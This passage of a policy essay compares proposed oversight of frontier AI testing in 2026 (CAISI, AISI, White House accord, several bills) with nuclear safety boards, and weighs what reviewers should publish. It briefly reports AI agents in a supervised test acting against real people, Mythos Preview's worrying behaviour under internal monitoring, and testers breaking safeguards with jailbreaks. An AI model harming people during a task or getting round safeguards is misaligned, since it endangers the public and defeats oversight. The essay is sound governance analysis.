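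OpenAI's GPT-5.6 had an easier route to release. At the administration's request, OpenAI first gave the model only to a small group of government-approved partners while CAISI did more safety testing. OpenAI released it generally about two weeks later, on 9 July. A White House official denied having given OpenAI a "green light" and told reporters that "no such permission is required or granted".

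Outsiders could not easily judge whether the delay had been useful. During the preview, the newsletter article *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo* found little independent evidence about the model. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, had published results, and METR, a nonprofit testing laboratory, had published an inconclusive evaluation.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) rates all three versions of the model "High" for both cyber and biological risk. In cybersecurity, that is one step below the company's top level, "Critical". In OpenAI's tests, the two stronger versions could find weaknesses in software but could not carry out a complete attack on a well-defended target without help. OpenAI strengthened its safeguards for this release and reports that the flagship version's safeguards block roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than before. It does not credit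 CAISI with the stronger safeguards in its summary of the main findings, and it may have planned them anyway.

### The framework nobody could read

The White House briefed the leading developers on its finished AI framework on 4 August and did not plan to publish it. Before the briefing, Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reported that the framework would probably mirror the evaluations already under way.

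According to Nolan's sources, the framework covers closed models (those whose weights the developer keeps private) that are state of the art and pose a national security risk, but it does not clearly define either condition. Companies should submit a version as close to launch as possible. Officials from several agencies run the review in secure settings with detailed access logs. Models with open weights appear to be outside the framework, although their safeguards are the easiest for users to remove.

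Nolan also cites a report that a developer's own employees would have limited access to the model during the review. This would address the risk of internal use, but a developer that releases a major model every two months would have restricted access to each one for 30 days, about half the release cycle. A company that would otherwise use the model for its own research would have a strong reason to decline a voluntary review or keep it short.

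On 9 September, 28 organisations, among them the progressive Center for American Progress and the conservative Americans for Prosperity, asked Trump to publish the White House's secret AI framework. In Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), they accepted that some details might have to stay secret but wanted the standards and structure made public. They argued that a framework known only to the largest companies would disadvantage smaller laboratories, and that Congress needed to see it before writing a law.

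### The senators' letter

Senator Mark Warner and four fellow Democrats, Kirsten Gillibrand, Chris Coons, Mark Kelly and Adam Schiff, wrote to the administration on 4 August, the day of the White House briefing. *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (2026), published by Warner's office, gives the text. The senators complained that nobody could predict when the government would act or on what grounds, and warned that customers who feared losing access to American models overnight might switch to Chinese ones. They did not object to government intervention as such, and accepted that officials might have had real security concerns about Anthropic's models.

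The senators asked nine questions. Several of them would make a good checklist for anyone drafting a review process:

- What standard decides that a model is too risky, and how does it separate a single jailbreak from a dangerous capability?
- Which officials decide, and under what legal authority?
- Can independent experts take part in the testing?
- How can a company present evidence, reply to findings or appeal?
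- Does the government keep a record when it informally tells a company to change a model?

The last question matters because an informal request can have the force of an order if the company knows that export controls may follow. The senators wanted an unclassified answer within 30 days, by early September. On 9 September, the 28 organisations were still asking for the framework's basic standards. The senators also argued that only a statute could make the process predictable, and Schiff proposed one, the MONITOR Act, in December.

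### From a proposed regulator to the White House accord

According to Lau and colleagues, Bloomberg reported on 17 July that administration officials were considering a more formal body, an independent regulator that would check the safety of AI models with industry input. The proposal was based on FINRA, the brokerage industry's self-regulator, which has power because federal law requires most brokerage firms that deal with the public to join it. An AI version would probably need a similar law before it could discipline a developer that refused to join.

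On 29 September the White House announced a voluntary accord instead. Trump signed it with leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control that each company should set up:

1. Internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and behaviour during training and use, covering cyber, biological and chemical risks and any unintended hacking.
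2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether staff fix the problems they find.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator that assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the company's board of directors that receives reports from all of these people.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to work out standards. The four layers are sensible, and large banks use a similar system, but none of the layers requires a government test, and the reports go to the company's own directors. Microsoft, which has a testing agreement with CAISI, was not among the six companies.

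Trump called the accord "morally binding", but Duball points out in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the White House announced no way to enforce it. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta described it as a start. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center wanted legal liability and regulation instead, because the public suffers when a company's risk-taking goes wrong.

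The accord allows for later laws based on the same steps. Trump also suggested that about ten people would join a committee to "watch over the whole enterprise", and promised to name someone to oversee the accord (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). As described, the committee would be the closest thing to a standing safety board in the executive branch, but without a statute it could see only what the companies chose to show it.

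The White House's Super Intelligence Force has since set a deadline of the end of 2026 for the third layer. This makes the task force a promoter of private auditing, which is a different job from testing models or reviewing the tests.

### Putting CAISI into law

The Great American AI Act, the House discussion draft from June, would give CAISI its own legal basis. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)* from Rep. Trahan's office, CAISI would sit in the Commerce Department under a director appointed by the Secretary. It would write voluntary guidelines, evaluate AI systems, track the technology's progress, and license the independent verification organizations that audit developers.

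The draft would authorise $100 million a year for CAISI from 2027 to 2029, at least fifteen times the recent annual budget of the ACRS. This comparison slightly overstates CAISI's advantage, since the ACRS doesn't pay for laboratories or computing power, and Congress would still have to appropriate the money each year. CAISI could also charge fees to large developers and to the auditors it licensed. Perhaps most usefully, it could pay technical experts more than the normal civil service scale allows, because it competes for staff with the companies whose models it tests, and they pay far more than the government does.

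If CAISI were established by statute, a later Commerce Secretary could not abolish it by memo, which would be a real gain. But it might not be independent of the Secretary, because the summary mentions no fixed term for the director and no protection from dismissal. The summary also lists no duty for developers to give CAISI a model before release. Government testers would apparently still depend on agreements, while private auditors would have a guaranteed right of access to company materials. A drafter who borrows this text should add a duty to give CAISI models before release.

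### Voluntary testing or a legal duty

The best argument for voluntary testing is that CAISI completed more than 40 evaluations while Congress passed none of the bills that would have required them. Voluntary agreements also adapt quickly. Since 2023, AISI has moved from asking chatbots questions to hacking exercises and then to simulated attacks on whole networks, and it expects to need networks with active defenders. A statute that prescribed particular tests in 2023 would have been outdated by 2026.

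Testing also depends on trust between developers and the institutes. Developers have given the institutes models without safeguards, and OpenAI kept repairing GPT-5.5's safeguards after AISI broke them. A company that expects a fine for every flaw may hand over only what the law requires and have its lawyers answer the testers' questions. Testers would then lose the informal help that makes a short test worthwhile, such as hearing where a model's own engineers think it is weakest.

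These are good reasons to let the institutes choose the tests, but they don't justify letting developers refuse testing. Voluntary testing works worst with the companies that most need it, those that are short of money, behind their rivals and inclined to skip a review that might delay a release. A legal duty would impose the same delay on every developer, so a cautious company would no longer fall behind its rivals by cooperating.

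The events of June also weaken the claim that the American system is voluntary. OpenAI held back GPT-5.6 at the government's request two weeks after the Commerce Department had forced Anthropic to shut down two models. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told Nolan that the administration was creating a "de facto licensing regime" behind closed doors. Thierer generally opposes heavy regulation, but his point supports a statute as much as it supports leaving developers alone. A developer under a legal duty would at least know the criteria and the deadline and be able to appeal, whereas an informal request offers none of these and is still hard to refuse.

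A good law could be short. It would require developers to give the institute their covered models, including a version without safeguards, set a fixed period for testing, and entitle the institute to test any fixes the developer makes. It would also give the developer a right of reply and let the institute choose its methods. A standing board could then review the institute's results and question its methods, as the ACRS does with the work of the NRC's staff.

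The duty should extend beyond the period before release. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* points out that Anthropic saw the model's most worrying behaviour only once its own staff were using it under monitoring. Anthropic had introduced a 24-hour review before wider internal use, but long tasks on live networks are hard to reproduce in a day. The think tank concludes that testing before release is necessary but cannot be the main means of control. The institutes would therefore need access while the developer is using a model internally, and again after release, when new versions and new methods of attack can invalidate the first result.

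## What the board may publish

In January 1956 the Power Reactor Development Company, a group of utilities led by Detroit Edison, asked the Atomic Energy Commission for a permit to build a reactor on Lake Erie in Michigan. The site was within 30 miles of both Detroit and Toledo. The reactor would use liquid sodium as its coolant and was far more complex than the water-cooled designs in earlier applications.

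The ACRS was then a committee the Commission had set up for its own use, and it reported in private. It wrote that there was too little information to be sure the reactor could run without endangering the public, though it did not call the reactor dangerous. It also doubted that the company could settle the open questions on its own schedule, and it urged the Commission to run more experiments first. An agency can easily withhold a finding like this, because officials can still say truthfully that no expert has called the plant unsafe.

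The committee's doubts became known in congressional hearings that year. The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which oversaw the Commission for both houses of Congress, was angry that nobody had told it about them, even though the law required the Commission to keep it "fully and currently informed". Members also learned that the Commission's chairman planned to attend the groundbreaking while his agency was still considering the permit.

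According to Nuclear News' *The enduring legacy of ACRS* (2023), the Commission would give the Joint Committee a copy of the report only if members kept it "administratively confidential". It refused to give Michigan a copy, saying "it would be inappropriate to disclose the contents of internal documents." In August, after the company had agreed to run tests, the Commission issued the permit. It added the word "conditional" to show that the safety questions had to be resolved before the reactor could operate.

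The Joint Committee's staff then studied how the Commission licensed reactors, and in 1957 recommended writing the ACRS into law. At the hearings that followed, Bowen and colleagues write, insurers and reactor vendors testified that the ACRS was good for safety. In its report, the Joint Committee called for "full, free, and frank discussion in public of the hazards" of each reactor.

Public Law 85-256 followed later that year. It requires the committee to report on every application for a commercial power reactor. The report goes into the record of the application and is open to the public "except to the extent that security classification prevents disclosure". This wording is worth copying because it gives only one ground for secrecy, and "to the extent" means that one classified paragraph does not hide the rest. The Commission could still have issued the Michigan permit under this law,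 but the people of Michigan could have read the committee's doubts first.

### What the nuclear boards publish

A public letter lets outsiders check particular claims. In 1964 the ACRS reviewed a reactor planned for Malibu, California, where an earthquake might cause a tsunami. The committee wrote that its consultants disagreed about how high the water would rise and that it was not prepared to settle the question. It also recorded the applicant's statement that flooding up to fifty feet above sea level would not damage the containment structure, a figure any geologist could then examine. Opponents later stopped the plant, and its earthquake resistance was one of the main issues.

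The committee can also raise a general worry without blaming one applicant. While reviewing the Dresden-2 reactor in Illinois in 1965, it became concerned that large pressure vessels might fail. It wrote a favourable letter on Dresden-2 and a separate one about pressure vessels, according to Nuclear News. An AI board that found the same weakness in several companies' models could also write a separate letter about it.

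The DNFSB must first send the Secretary of Energy a draft of any formal recommendation and allow 30 days for comments, but the Secretary cannot block publication. Once the Secretary receives the final version, the board must promptly make it public, print it in the Federal Register and invite comments for another 30 days. The board also posts its letters to the department and its resident inspectors' weekly reports on its website, so a reader can follow one problem at one plant for months. It withholds classified material, as the ACRS does, and since 2019 it has also withheld the department's internal drafts.

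### What the testing institutes have published

Neither CAISI nor Britain's AISI has a statutory duty to publish what it finds about a model. In May 2024 AISI published results for five models but identified them only by colours. Readers could learn that a leading model had answered dangerous chemistry questions well, but not which company had made it.

Later that year the two institutes began to publish joint reports that named the models. The reports covered Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet in November and OpenAI's o1 in December. The institutes had tested both models before release but published the reports afterwards, too late for anyone deciding whether to use the models at launch. AISI has since published detailed results for Claude Mythos Preview and an account of the July 2026 test in which agents it was supervising acted against real people.

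Only a few of CAISI's evaluations have led to public reports on named models. One of the most critical, from September 2025, covered models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. CAISI needed no permission, because DeepSeek had released the weights and anyone could download them and repeat the tests. But this means the institute can speak most freely about foreign competitors, and American officials have the least reason to mind bad news about them.

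For unreleased models, outsiders can't tell whether a developer may veto a report or only comment on a draft, because the institutes do not appear to have published their testing agreements. The difference may be small in practice. A developer that dislikes a report can decline to supply its next model, and an institute that knows this may soften its wording without being asked. The ACRS does not have this problem, since a company that wants to build a reactor cannot avoid the committee's review.

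### What California keeps closed

SB 53, the California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), requires large developers to publish a report when they release a new frontier model. The report must summarise the developer's assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and how far outside evaluators took part. The state's Office of Emergency Services and Attorney General receive further material, and the law exempts three kinds of it from public records requests:

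- reports of critical safety incidents
- developers' assessments of catastrophic risk from their own internal use of models
- reports from employees who work on safety and believe that their company is creating a serious danger or breaking the law

California's constitution requires the legislature to justify any such limit on public access. The legislature found that releasing these documents could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. This is a good reason to keep a report confidential while a developer is still dealing with the incident, but it is less convincing two years later, and the exemption has no end date.

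The Attorney General and the Office of Emergency Services may, but need not, send incident reports and employees' reports to the legislature, the Governor or the federal government. They must first "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets and security. The clause does not mention the assessments of internal use, which may describe a company's most capable models.

From 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must produce a yearly report on incidents, using "anonymized and aggregated" information. Because there are few large frontier developers, a detailed account of an incident would often identify the company, but an account vague enough to protect it might be of little use. For example, a reader could learn that there had been four incidents but not whether one model caused them all.

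Developers may also redact what they publish, but they must describe and justify each redaction and keep the original for five years. They don't have to send it to the state, so an official who suspected that a company had hidden a bad result would have to request the original. The Carnegie Endowment report *Trust but Verify* explains that SB 53 is meant to generate evidence for later policy. Much of the best evidence will reach a few state employees but not the researchers who could make the most use of it.

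### Closed sessions in Warner's bill

Warner's AI Risk Board would have to follow the Federal Advisory Committee Act's rules on public notice, minutes and open meetings. Under the act, the head of the host agency can close part of a meeting only for reasons listed in the Government in the Sunshine Act, a separate open-meetings law, and must put those reasons in writing. A committee that holds closed meetings must also publish a summary of its activities at least once a year.

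The U.S. Senate draft repeats the requirements for notice and minutes. But it allows closed sessions, "notwithstanding" the act's section on meetings, whenever the Secretary of Commerce determines that the discussion involves classified information, sensitive cybersecurity vulnerabilities, threat information, proprietary business information, or anything else exempt from the Freedom of Information Act.

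The last of these is much wider than it looks. The Freedom of Information Act exempts internal government deliberations, such as drafts and memos between agencies, but Congress deliberately left that exemption out of the Sunshine Act. The AI Risk Board would include appointees of five federal bodies and would spend much of its time on drafts, so the Secretary could probably close almost any meeting. A lawyer could also argue that "notwithstanding" removes the duties to give written reasons and publish a yearly summary.

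The draft does not require the board to publish its conclusions either. The board would "develop" best practices and a process for judging dangerous capabilities, but would have no duty to report to Congress. The advisory committee law would make some of the board's papers public, but someone would have to request them and then argue about exemptions. A better draft would drop the fifth ground, let the board vote on closing a session, and require a public summary within a fixed time.

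Other parts of the draft affect what outsiders can learn:

- NIST would keep a registry of frontier models, in which a developer could attest that it had submitted its model to the NSA's test-bed. The draft refers to "a registry of frontier models that are available to the public", which leaves it unclear whether the models or the registry must be public.
- The NSA could limit what researchers publish about tests in the test-bed, to the extent necessary to protect classified or proprietary information.
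- NIST would have to consult a developer before publishing information about a safety incident involving its system. The developer would have no veto, but the draft sets no time limit for the consultation.

### Assessors' reports in the FRONTIER Act

The July FRONTIER Act has the most detailed publication rules of the federal bills, but they apply to private assessors because the bill has no board. Its strictest rules cover developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. An independent verification organization would assess each of these developers at least every six months and send its report to the Under Secretary of Commerce and the developer at the same time. The developer therefore could not negotiate the wording before the government saw it.

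The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report. It may remove material, or leave it in a confidential annex, only as far as is "reasonably necessary" to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, its "risk-prevention mechanisms", public safety, national security or personal privacy. It must describe and justify each cut. Federal officials, and state attorneys general who have opted in, can ask the Under Secretary to review a redaction, and the Under Secretary must decide within 30 days. A developer that breaks the publication rules faces a penalty of up to $1 million a day.

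This is better than SB 53, but the text from the U.S. House of Representatives has some gaps that a later draft should close.

The company under criticism edits the public version. Its "risk-prevention mechanisms" are the filters, training methods and monitoring meant to keep a model safe, and these are the main subject of an assessment. A developer could argue that it must protect even a finding that its filter fails. The bill should let companies withhold details of how a safeguard works, but not findings about whether it works.

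A second gap is that the duty to publish covers only the regular reports. If an assessor decides between reports that an earlier favourable finding no longer holds, it must tell the government and the developer within seven days, but it need not tell the public. The favourable report could stay on the company's website for months after the assessor had withdrawn its conclusion. The developer's written response and the assessor's opinion of it also go to the government without any duty to publish them, so a reader would see what the assessor recommended but not whether the company did it.

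The public could not challenge a redaction either, because of the bill's exemption from public records requests. A journalist, for example, could not ask a judge to compare the redacted and unredacted versions.

The July bill also lets a developer delay the transparency report due on release day if it is supplying the model confidentially for security reasons. The Under Secretary gets the report immediately, and the public gets it when the developer first supplies the model without those restrictions. This delay is sensible because a specific event ends it.

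The gaps would matter more under Trahan's November revision. If the revision keeps the July rules, its new regulator could block a model because of a supplemental report that only the government and the company could read. Customers would know that the government had blocked the model but could not judge whether the decision was reasonable.

### The argument for secrecy

The best case for keeping a board's findings secret is that a report on a dangerous capability can teach it. The argument needs four premises:

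1. The report contains information that would help someone misuse a model.
2. That person could not easily get the information elsewhere.
3. The likely harm is greater than the benefit of letting the public read it.
4. No shorter or later version would keep most of the benefit and avoid most of the harm.

The first premise is true of methods and much less true of results. AISI's April report on Mythos Preview gave the number of attempts and the number of steps the model completed, and nobody could attack a network with those figures. A report on a jailbreak can likewise state that it took six hours to develop without printing the jailbreak itself. But results can still help a criminal decide which model is worth trying, and someone who knows that a universal jailbreak exists may search for it longer.

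Whether an attacker could find the information elsewhere depends largely on whether the model is available. Before release, outsiders cannot use a jailbreak unless they have stolen the weights. After release, skilled attackers will run their own tests. Publishing a jailbreak method is most dangerous when the public has the model and the developer has not fixed the flaw. But if a test drew out weapons knowledge, such as a missing step in making a pathogen, that knowledge is dangerous whichever model produced it, even after the developer has repaired the model.

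The third premise tends to leave out the people who would use a report for defence. A hospital that learns that models can now take over weakly defended networks has a reason to improve its own defences. Insurers can change their prices, and legislators can find out whether a law is working. These benefits are harder to picture than a terrorist with instructions for a weapon, but they are much more certain. For a few biological and nuclear findings, the possible harm is so large that secrecy is still the better choice.

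The fourth premise is the weakest, because a board can publish its conclusion without the dangerous detail. The ACRS has worked this way since 1957, publishing its letters and withholding classified material. A board can also delay publication, just as security researchers often give a company 90 days to fix a software flaw before they publish the details. Delay does not help once a model's weights are openly released, because the developer cannot recall copies that people have already downloaded, so the board has to give its warning before release.

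Confidential reports to legislators are a poor substitute for public ones. The Commission offered the Joint Committee a confidential report in 1956, and the Committee was not satisfied. Legislators who promise secrecy can question officials in private, but they can't explain to voters or colleagues why a law needs to change. Confidential reports are useful for the classified annex, but they shouldn't replace the public conclusion.

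A developer's training methods may be trade secrets worth billions of dollars. A board sometimes has to discuss them to explain a result, but it rarely has to publish them. Readers can understand that a model helped testers plan an attack without knowing what data the developer used. Companies may also label a finding a trade secret because they would lose customers if it were published. A statute could define the term narrowly enough to exclude embarrassing test results, since these are not secret methods.

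Engineers may also speak less frankly if their words could become public. This is a good reason to protect interview notes and early drafts, but not to hide the board's own conclusions. The DNFSB's 2019 rules protect such notes and drafts without hiding the conclusions. The case for confidentiality is stronger for CAISI and AISI than for a board with legal rights of access, because a developer that cooperates voluntarily can stop talking altogether. Drafters who give a board firm information rights can therefore require it to publish more.

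### What a reader could check

The table applies these replies to five situations. The 90-day limit is borrowed from software security, and a drafter could choose another.

| Situation | What the board could publish | What it would hold back | What a reader could check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests find no serious danger | Full report on the day of release | Trade secrets | Some of the results, by repeating tests on the released model |
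| A safeguard fails but the developer can fix it | Notice of an unresolved problem, with a date for a second test | The method, until the fix works or for 90 days at most | Whether the second result appeared on time |
| The model can help to make a weapon | Type of weapon, conclusion, and level of access the testers had | Questions and answers, in a classified annex | Whether the developer's public claims match the conclusion |
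| The developer plans to release the weights | Conclusion before release | Details of any attack | Whether the developer went ahead, and its reasons |
| Only the developer's staff use the model | That a review took place and whether the board objected | The model's name and abilities, until release | After release, how long the developer had known of the objection |

In the weapons case, the reader has to trust the board about the most important fact. The board could help a little by publishing how its members voted and letting dissenters explain why, as ACRS members can when they disagree with a letter. It could also publish a digital fingerprint of the classified annex, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. If the government later declassified the annex, anyone could confirm that it was the document the board had approved.

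The statute must also specify who decides on redactions. The developer should see the report first and have a short period, perhaps ten days, to propose redactions with reasons. Security officials should decide what is classified, and the board should decide on all other redactions. The board should publish on a fixed date even if the developer or the host agency has not replied.

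## What happens when the board objects

In 1959 the ACRS reviewed a reactor planned for Piqua, Ohio, that would be cooled by an organic liquid instead of water. The committee wrote that the project would not "be without undue public hazard" unless it had a more substantial containment system, the structure that holds in radioactive material after an accident. The committee could not require this, but the applicant accepted the recommendation.

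### The record of ACRS advice

Bowen and colleagues describe two similar cases from the 1960s. In its 1964 review of the Connecticut Yankee plant, the committee worried that pressure inside the reactor could shoot a control rod out of the core. Control rods absorb neutrons and hold back the chain reaction, so ejecting one would make the power surge. Designers of large water-cooled reactors changed their plans to prevent this. In a 1966 letter, the committee wrote that emergency planning for accidents had received too little attention. The letter helped bring about the minimum requirements that the regulator eventually set for emergency plans at nuclear power plants.

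More recent advice has mostly led to smaller changes. In 2020 the committee found that NuScale's small reactor could operate safely, but it listed several problems to revisit. One was that the neutron-absorbing boron in the cooling water might become diluted and let the chain reaction restart. By the time NuScale applied in 2022 for approval of a more powerful version, it had changed the design to deal with these problems, and the committee recommended approval. In 2025 the committee supported the restart of the Palisades plant in Michigan. It also advised the NRC's staff on cracks in the plant's steam generator tubes and said it would follow the first months of operation.

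In its report for fiscal year 2023, the committee wrote that the NRC had fully adopted, or would fully adopt, about 85 percent of that year's recommendations, and would partly adopt the rest. This is a high rate for a body that can only advise, but the committee calculated it itself and gave a minor correction the same weight as a new containment system. A committee that wants to keep its influence may also avoid recommendations it expects the staff to refuse.

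In 1956, the Atomic Energy Commission granted the permit for the Michigan reactor despite the committee's doubts. The reactor, later called Fermi 1, was running in October 1966 when a loose piece of metal blocked the flow of sodium coolant and some of the fuel melted. No dangerous release of radiation followed. The committee had said only that it lacked the evidence to judge, so the accident does not settle who was right in 1956. But the Commission had allowed construction to start before anyone had that evidence, and a reactor is much harder to refuse once it is half-built.

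The Michigan case came before the committee had its statute. Bowen and colleagues concede that today's reviews are less dramatic and have less impact, partly because the NRC's staff know far more than their predecessors did.

The Piqua applicant probably agreed to strengthen its containment because it needed a permit. If it had refused, it would have had to wait while the Commission decided whether to approve a reactor that its own experts had called a hazard, and that would have cost the company more than the stronger containment. A developer that needs nobody's permission to release a model does not face this choice, so an AI board with the same powers as the ACRS could have much less influence.

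### The DNFSB's procedure, step by step

The Department of Energy doesn't need a licence for most of its weapons plants, so Congress had to give the DNFSB's advice some force in another way. It required the department to respond by set deadlines, and the U.S. Code's *Board recommendations* (2023) sets out the steps.

| Step | Who acts | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Draft recommendation, with findings and data | Board | At least 30 days before the final version |
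| Comments on the draft | Secretary of Energy | 30 days; the board may allow more |
| Final recommendation | Board | Publication promptly after the Secretary receives it, then 30 days for public comment |
| Written acceptance or rejection, in whole or in part | Secretary | 45 days from publication; the board may allow up to 45 more |
| After a rejection, a reaffirmed or revised recommendation | Board | No deadline |
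| Final decision, with reasons | Secretary | 30 days from the board's notice |
| Implementation plan for whatever the Secretary accepts | Secretary | 90 days from publication of the final decision, or 135 if the Secretary explains the delay |
| Completion of the plan | Secretary | One year; if it takes longer, a report to Congress |

Congress added the draft stage in 2013. It lets the department correct factual errors before the board takes a public position, but it also adds a month to the process and lets officials argue privately for softer wording.

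The Secretary can reject a recommendation twice and is then free to ignore it. The Secretary must publish the second rejection in the Federal Register and send a written report to six congressional committees, three in each house, including those that set the department's budget and write the annual defence authorization act. A Secretary who expects to face those committees after an accident has a good reason to take the board seriously. If no committee is interested, the reporting duty puts little pressure on the Secretary.

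A Secretary who accepts a recommendation must write a plan and carry it out within a year or explain the delay to Congress. If the work proves impracticable for lack of money or because it would interfere with the weapons stockpile, the Secretary must report this to the President and the committees. The statute sets no fine for missing a deadline, and it does not let the board give the department orders.

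If nobody asks for an extension and the Secretary accepts at once, the department has up to 165 days from the board's draft to produce a plan and up to 530 days to finish the work.

For an "imminent or severe threat to public health and safety", a faster procedure replaces the draft, the comment periods and the 45 days. The board sends its recommendation to the President and the Secretary of Energy at the same time, with a copy to the Secretary of Defense. The Secretary of Energy advises the President, who decides. The board must promptly publish the recommendation, apart from anything classified, and the President must promptly give the committees the decision and the reasons. The procedure appeals to people drafting rules for AI boards mainly because it takes the decision away from the department whose plant is in question. It sets no fixed deadline for the President's decision.

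The board has issued only a handful of formal recommendations in the past decade and does most of its work through weaker tools. Besides reporting requirements and hearings, the DNFSB's *Our Impact* lists advice letters and discussions between the two staffs. A board needs lighter tools like these for everyday use when its strongest one takes months.

### An earthquake at Los Alamos

Recommendation 2009-2, about the plutonium building at Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico, shows how the procedure works. The department's own safety analysis had found that a severe earthquake could start a fire inside, release plutonium, and expose someone at the edge of the site to a radiation dose more than 100 times the department's guideline. The department had approved the analysis and kept the building in use.

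The board sent its recommendation in October 2009, before the draft stage existed. It asked for quick measures to reduce the danger and a long-term plan to help the building and its safety systems survive an earthquake. Energy Secretary Steven Chu accepted the recommendation in February 2010, and the department sent its implementation plan in July, about nine months after the recommendation.

The laboratory cleared out flammable material and began to strengthen the building. Further engineering studies found more structural weaknesses, and more than ten years later the board was still pressing the department about the building's safety systems. The law's one-year target for finishing a plan had little effect on a job this large.

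The recommendation still changed something that the department had been willing to tolerate. The department knew about the dose before the board wrote, but the board added a public demand with a deadline, and the quick measures followed. The long-term work was slow because it needed money, engineers and a building that the weapons programme could not spare, and a board can provide none of these.

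The department cannot declare a recommendation finished on its own. The DNFSB's *Board Policy Statement on Recommendations* (2021) covers how the board oversees the department's response and closes each recommendation itself. An AI statute should have a similar rule, because a developer that promises to fix a safeguard will usually think it has succeeded before an outsider does.

### AI drafts that leave the decision with the developer

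Warner's July bill, S. 5061, would give its AI Risk Board the lowest level of authority, and nobody would have to follow the board's best practices. These would cover matters such as the format of model cards (the technical descriptions that developers publish), cybersecurity, risks from a company's own employees, and how much a developer should spend on safety research. King & Spalding points out that the bill would neither require government approval before release nor make developers fix what the testers find.

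The bill's fines apply only to developers that fail to give the NSA access in time. The director of NIST would report the failure to the Attorney General, who would have to give the developer seven days to avoid a fine by withdrawing the model from the market and handing over access.

Under the U.S. Senate text, a developer that does not give the NSA its model on time owes a fine for each day the model is available without the NSA's "voluntary security guidance". The NSA has no deadline for issuing that guidance, so a developer that handed over its model late could keep paying while it waited for advice it was free to ignore. The drafters should end the fine on the day the NSA gets access.

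S. 2938, from Hawley and Blumenthal, would ban a developer from releasing its model and fine it at least $1 million a day if it refused to take part in testing. The Energy Department would have to give each developer a formal report on the risks it found and possible safety measures, but the U.S. Senate text does not require the developer to act on the report. A developer that cooperated fully could therefore release its model the day after receiving a terrible result.

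The bill's sponsors chose this approach because they wanted to collect evidence first. Within 360 days the Energy Secretary would have to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight, including recommendations on licensing. But a developer could release many dangerous models before Congress acted on the plan.

Neither bill includes a duty to respond. Adding one to S. 2938 would take a few lines. A developer that received a report of a serious risk would have to state in writing, before release, which of the safety measures it would adopt and why it rejected the others. The Energy Department would publish the response, leaving out any dangerous details.

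### The EU's scientific panel

The European Union gives its advisers more direct access to someone with power. Its AI Act, adopted in 2024, provides for a scientific panel of independent experts to advise the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models.

Under Article 90 of the act, the panel can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a concrete and identifiable risk at Union level, or if it thinks that a model meets the act's conditions for "systemic risk". Meeting those conditions brings extra duties for the company that provides the model. The alert has to set out the facts and the panel's reasons.

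The Commission can then request documents, evaluate the model, and require the provider to reduce a serious risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. If the provider refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Under the act's timetable, the Commission could begin using these powers in August 2026.

The panel can only advise. Under the act, the Commission "may" use its powers after an alert but has no deadline for a public reply, so officials could leave an unwelcome alert unanswered. Still, the panel can object to a particular model and send its objection to an office that can stop the model, neither of which the AI Risk Board could do. Combining the EU's alert with the DNFSB's 45-day answer would work better than either has alone, although 45 days is too long for most AI models.

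### AI drafts with binding rules or stop power

Warner moved a long way up the scale between July and September. On 24 September he and Brian Schatz introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act, which would create an AI Safety Board. Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026) reports that the board would sit in the Commerce Department and set enforceable technical standards and security controls. Developers would have to write safety plans and report incidents within 30 days, or within 72 hours for imminent threats to national security.

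This board would write its own rules, whereas California's SB 1047 board could only approve or reject rules written by an agency. But a standard works best against a danger that somebody foresaw. If a model did something alarming that no standard covered, the board might have to write a new one while the model was in use. A drafter could address this with a general standard, such as one that bars developers from releasing a model with a serious known risk they have not reduced.

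Romney's S. 5616 would let the Under Secretary of Commerce in charge of the AI Safety Review Office prohibit a model after finding that its developer had done too little about a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber risk to national security. The Under Secretary would have to notify the developer within five days of completing the review and explain the decision.

The developer could then ask for a second review or appeal to the Secretary of Commerce, and either would take up to 90 days. Under the U.S. Senate text, anyone who knowingly released a prohibited model could go to prison for up to ten years. A breach of any part of the bill could cost up to $1 million a day. Two features of the wording weaken this power:

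- The bill never expressly tells a developer to wait for the end of a review. It requires a test, a written notice and the results, and it bans the release of a model that the Under Secretary has already prohibited. A developer could argue that it may release on the day after it sends the notice.
- The five-day notice is a condition of the prohibition. If the Under Secretary sent it on the sixth day, the developer could argue that the power had lapsed for that review.

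The bill could solve the first problem with a sentence that bars release until the review ends and sets a fixed limit on how long the review can take. The Secretary might be able to solve it by regulation, since the bill allows regulations on timelines, but a drafter should not leave something this important to a later official.

The July version of the FRONTIER Act relied mainly on publicity and later enforcement. A large developer's yearly audit report would go to the Under Secretary, the Attorney General and any state attorneys general who had opted in, according to the Office of Representative Trahan. The bill allowed temporary emergency orders, but in ordinary cases a bad audit would not stop a release, so ARI complained that developers would still make the decision. Trahan published a summary of a revised bill on 19 November 2026, according to Targeted News Service. The revision would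 let a new regulator block a model if necessary, or order the developer to fix specific problems, which is useful because most problems do not justify a ban.

The SAFE AI Act would give the Secretary of Commerce the power to order an emergency stop, which would work only if officials noticed the danger and acted in time. The MONITOR Act would require approval before release, so a developer would have to wait for officials to decide, however long they took.

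The table places these drafts on the scale by what would follow a bad finding about one model.

| Draft | What follows a bad finding | Who decides on release | Level of authority |
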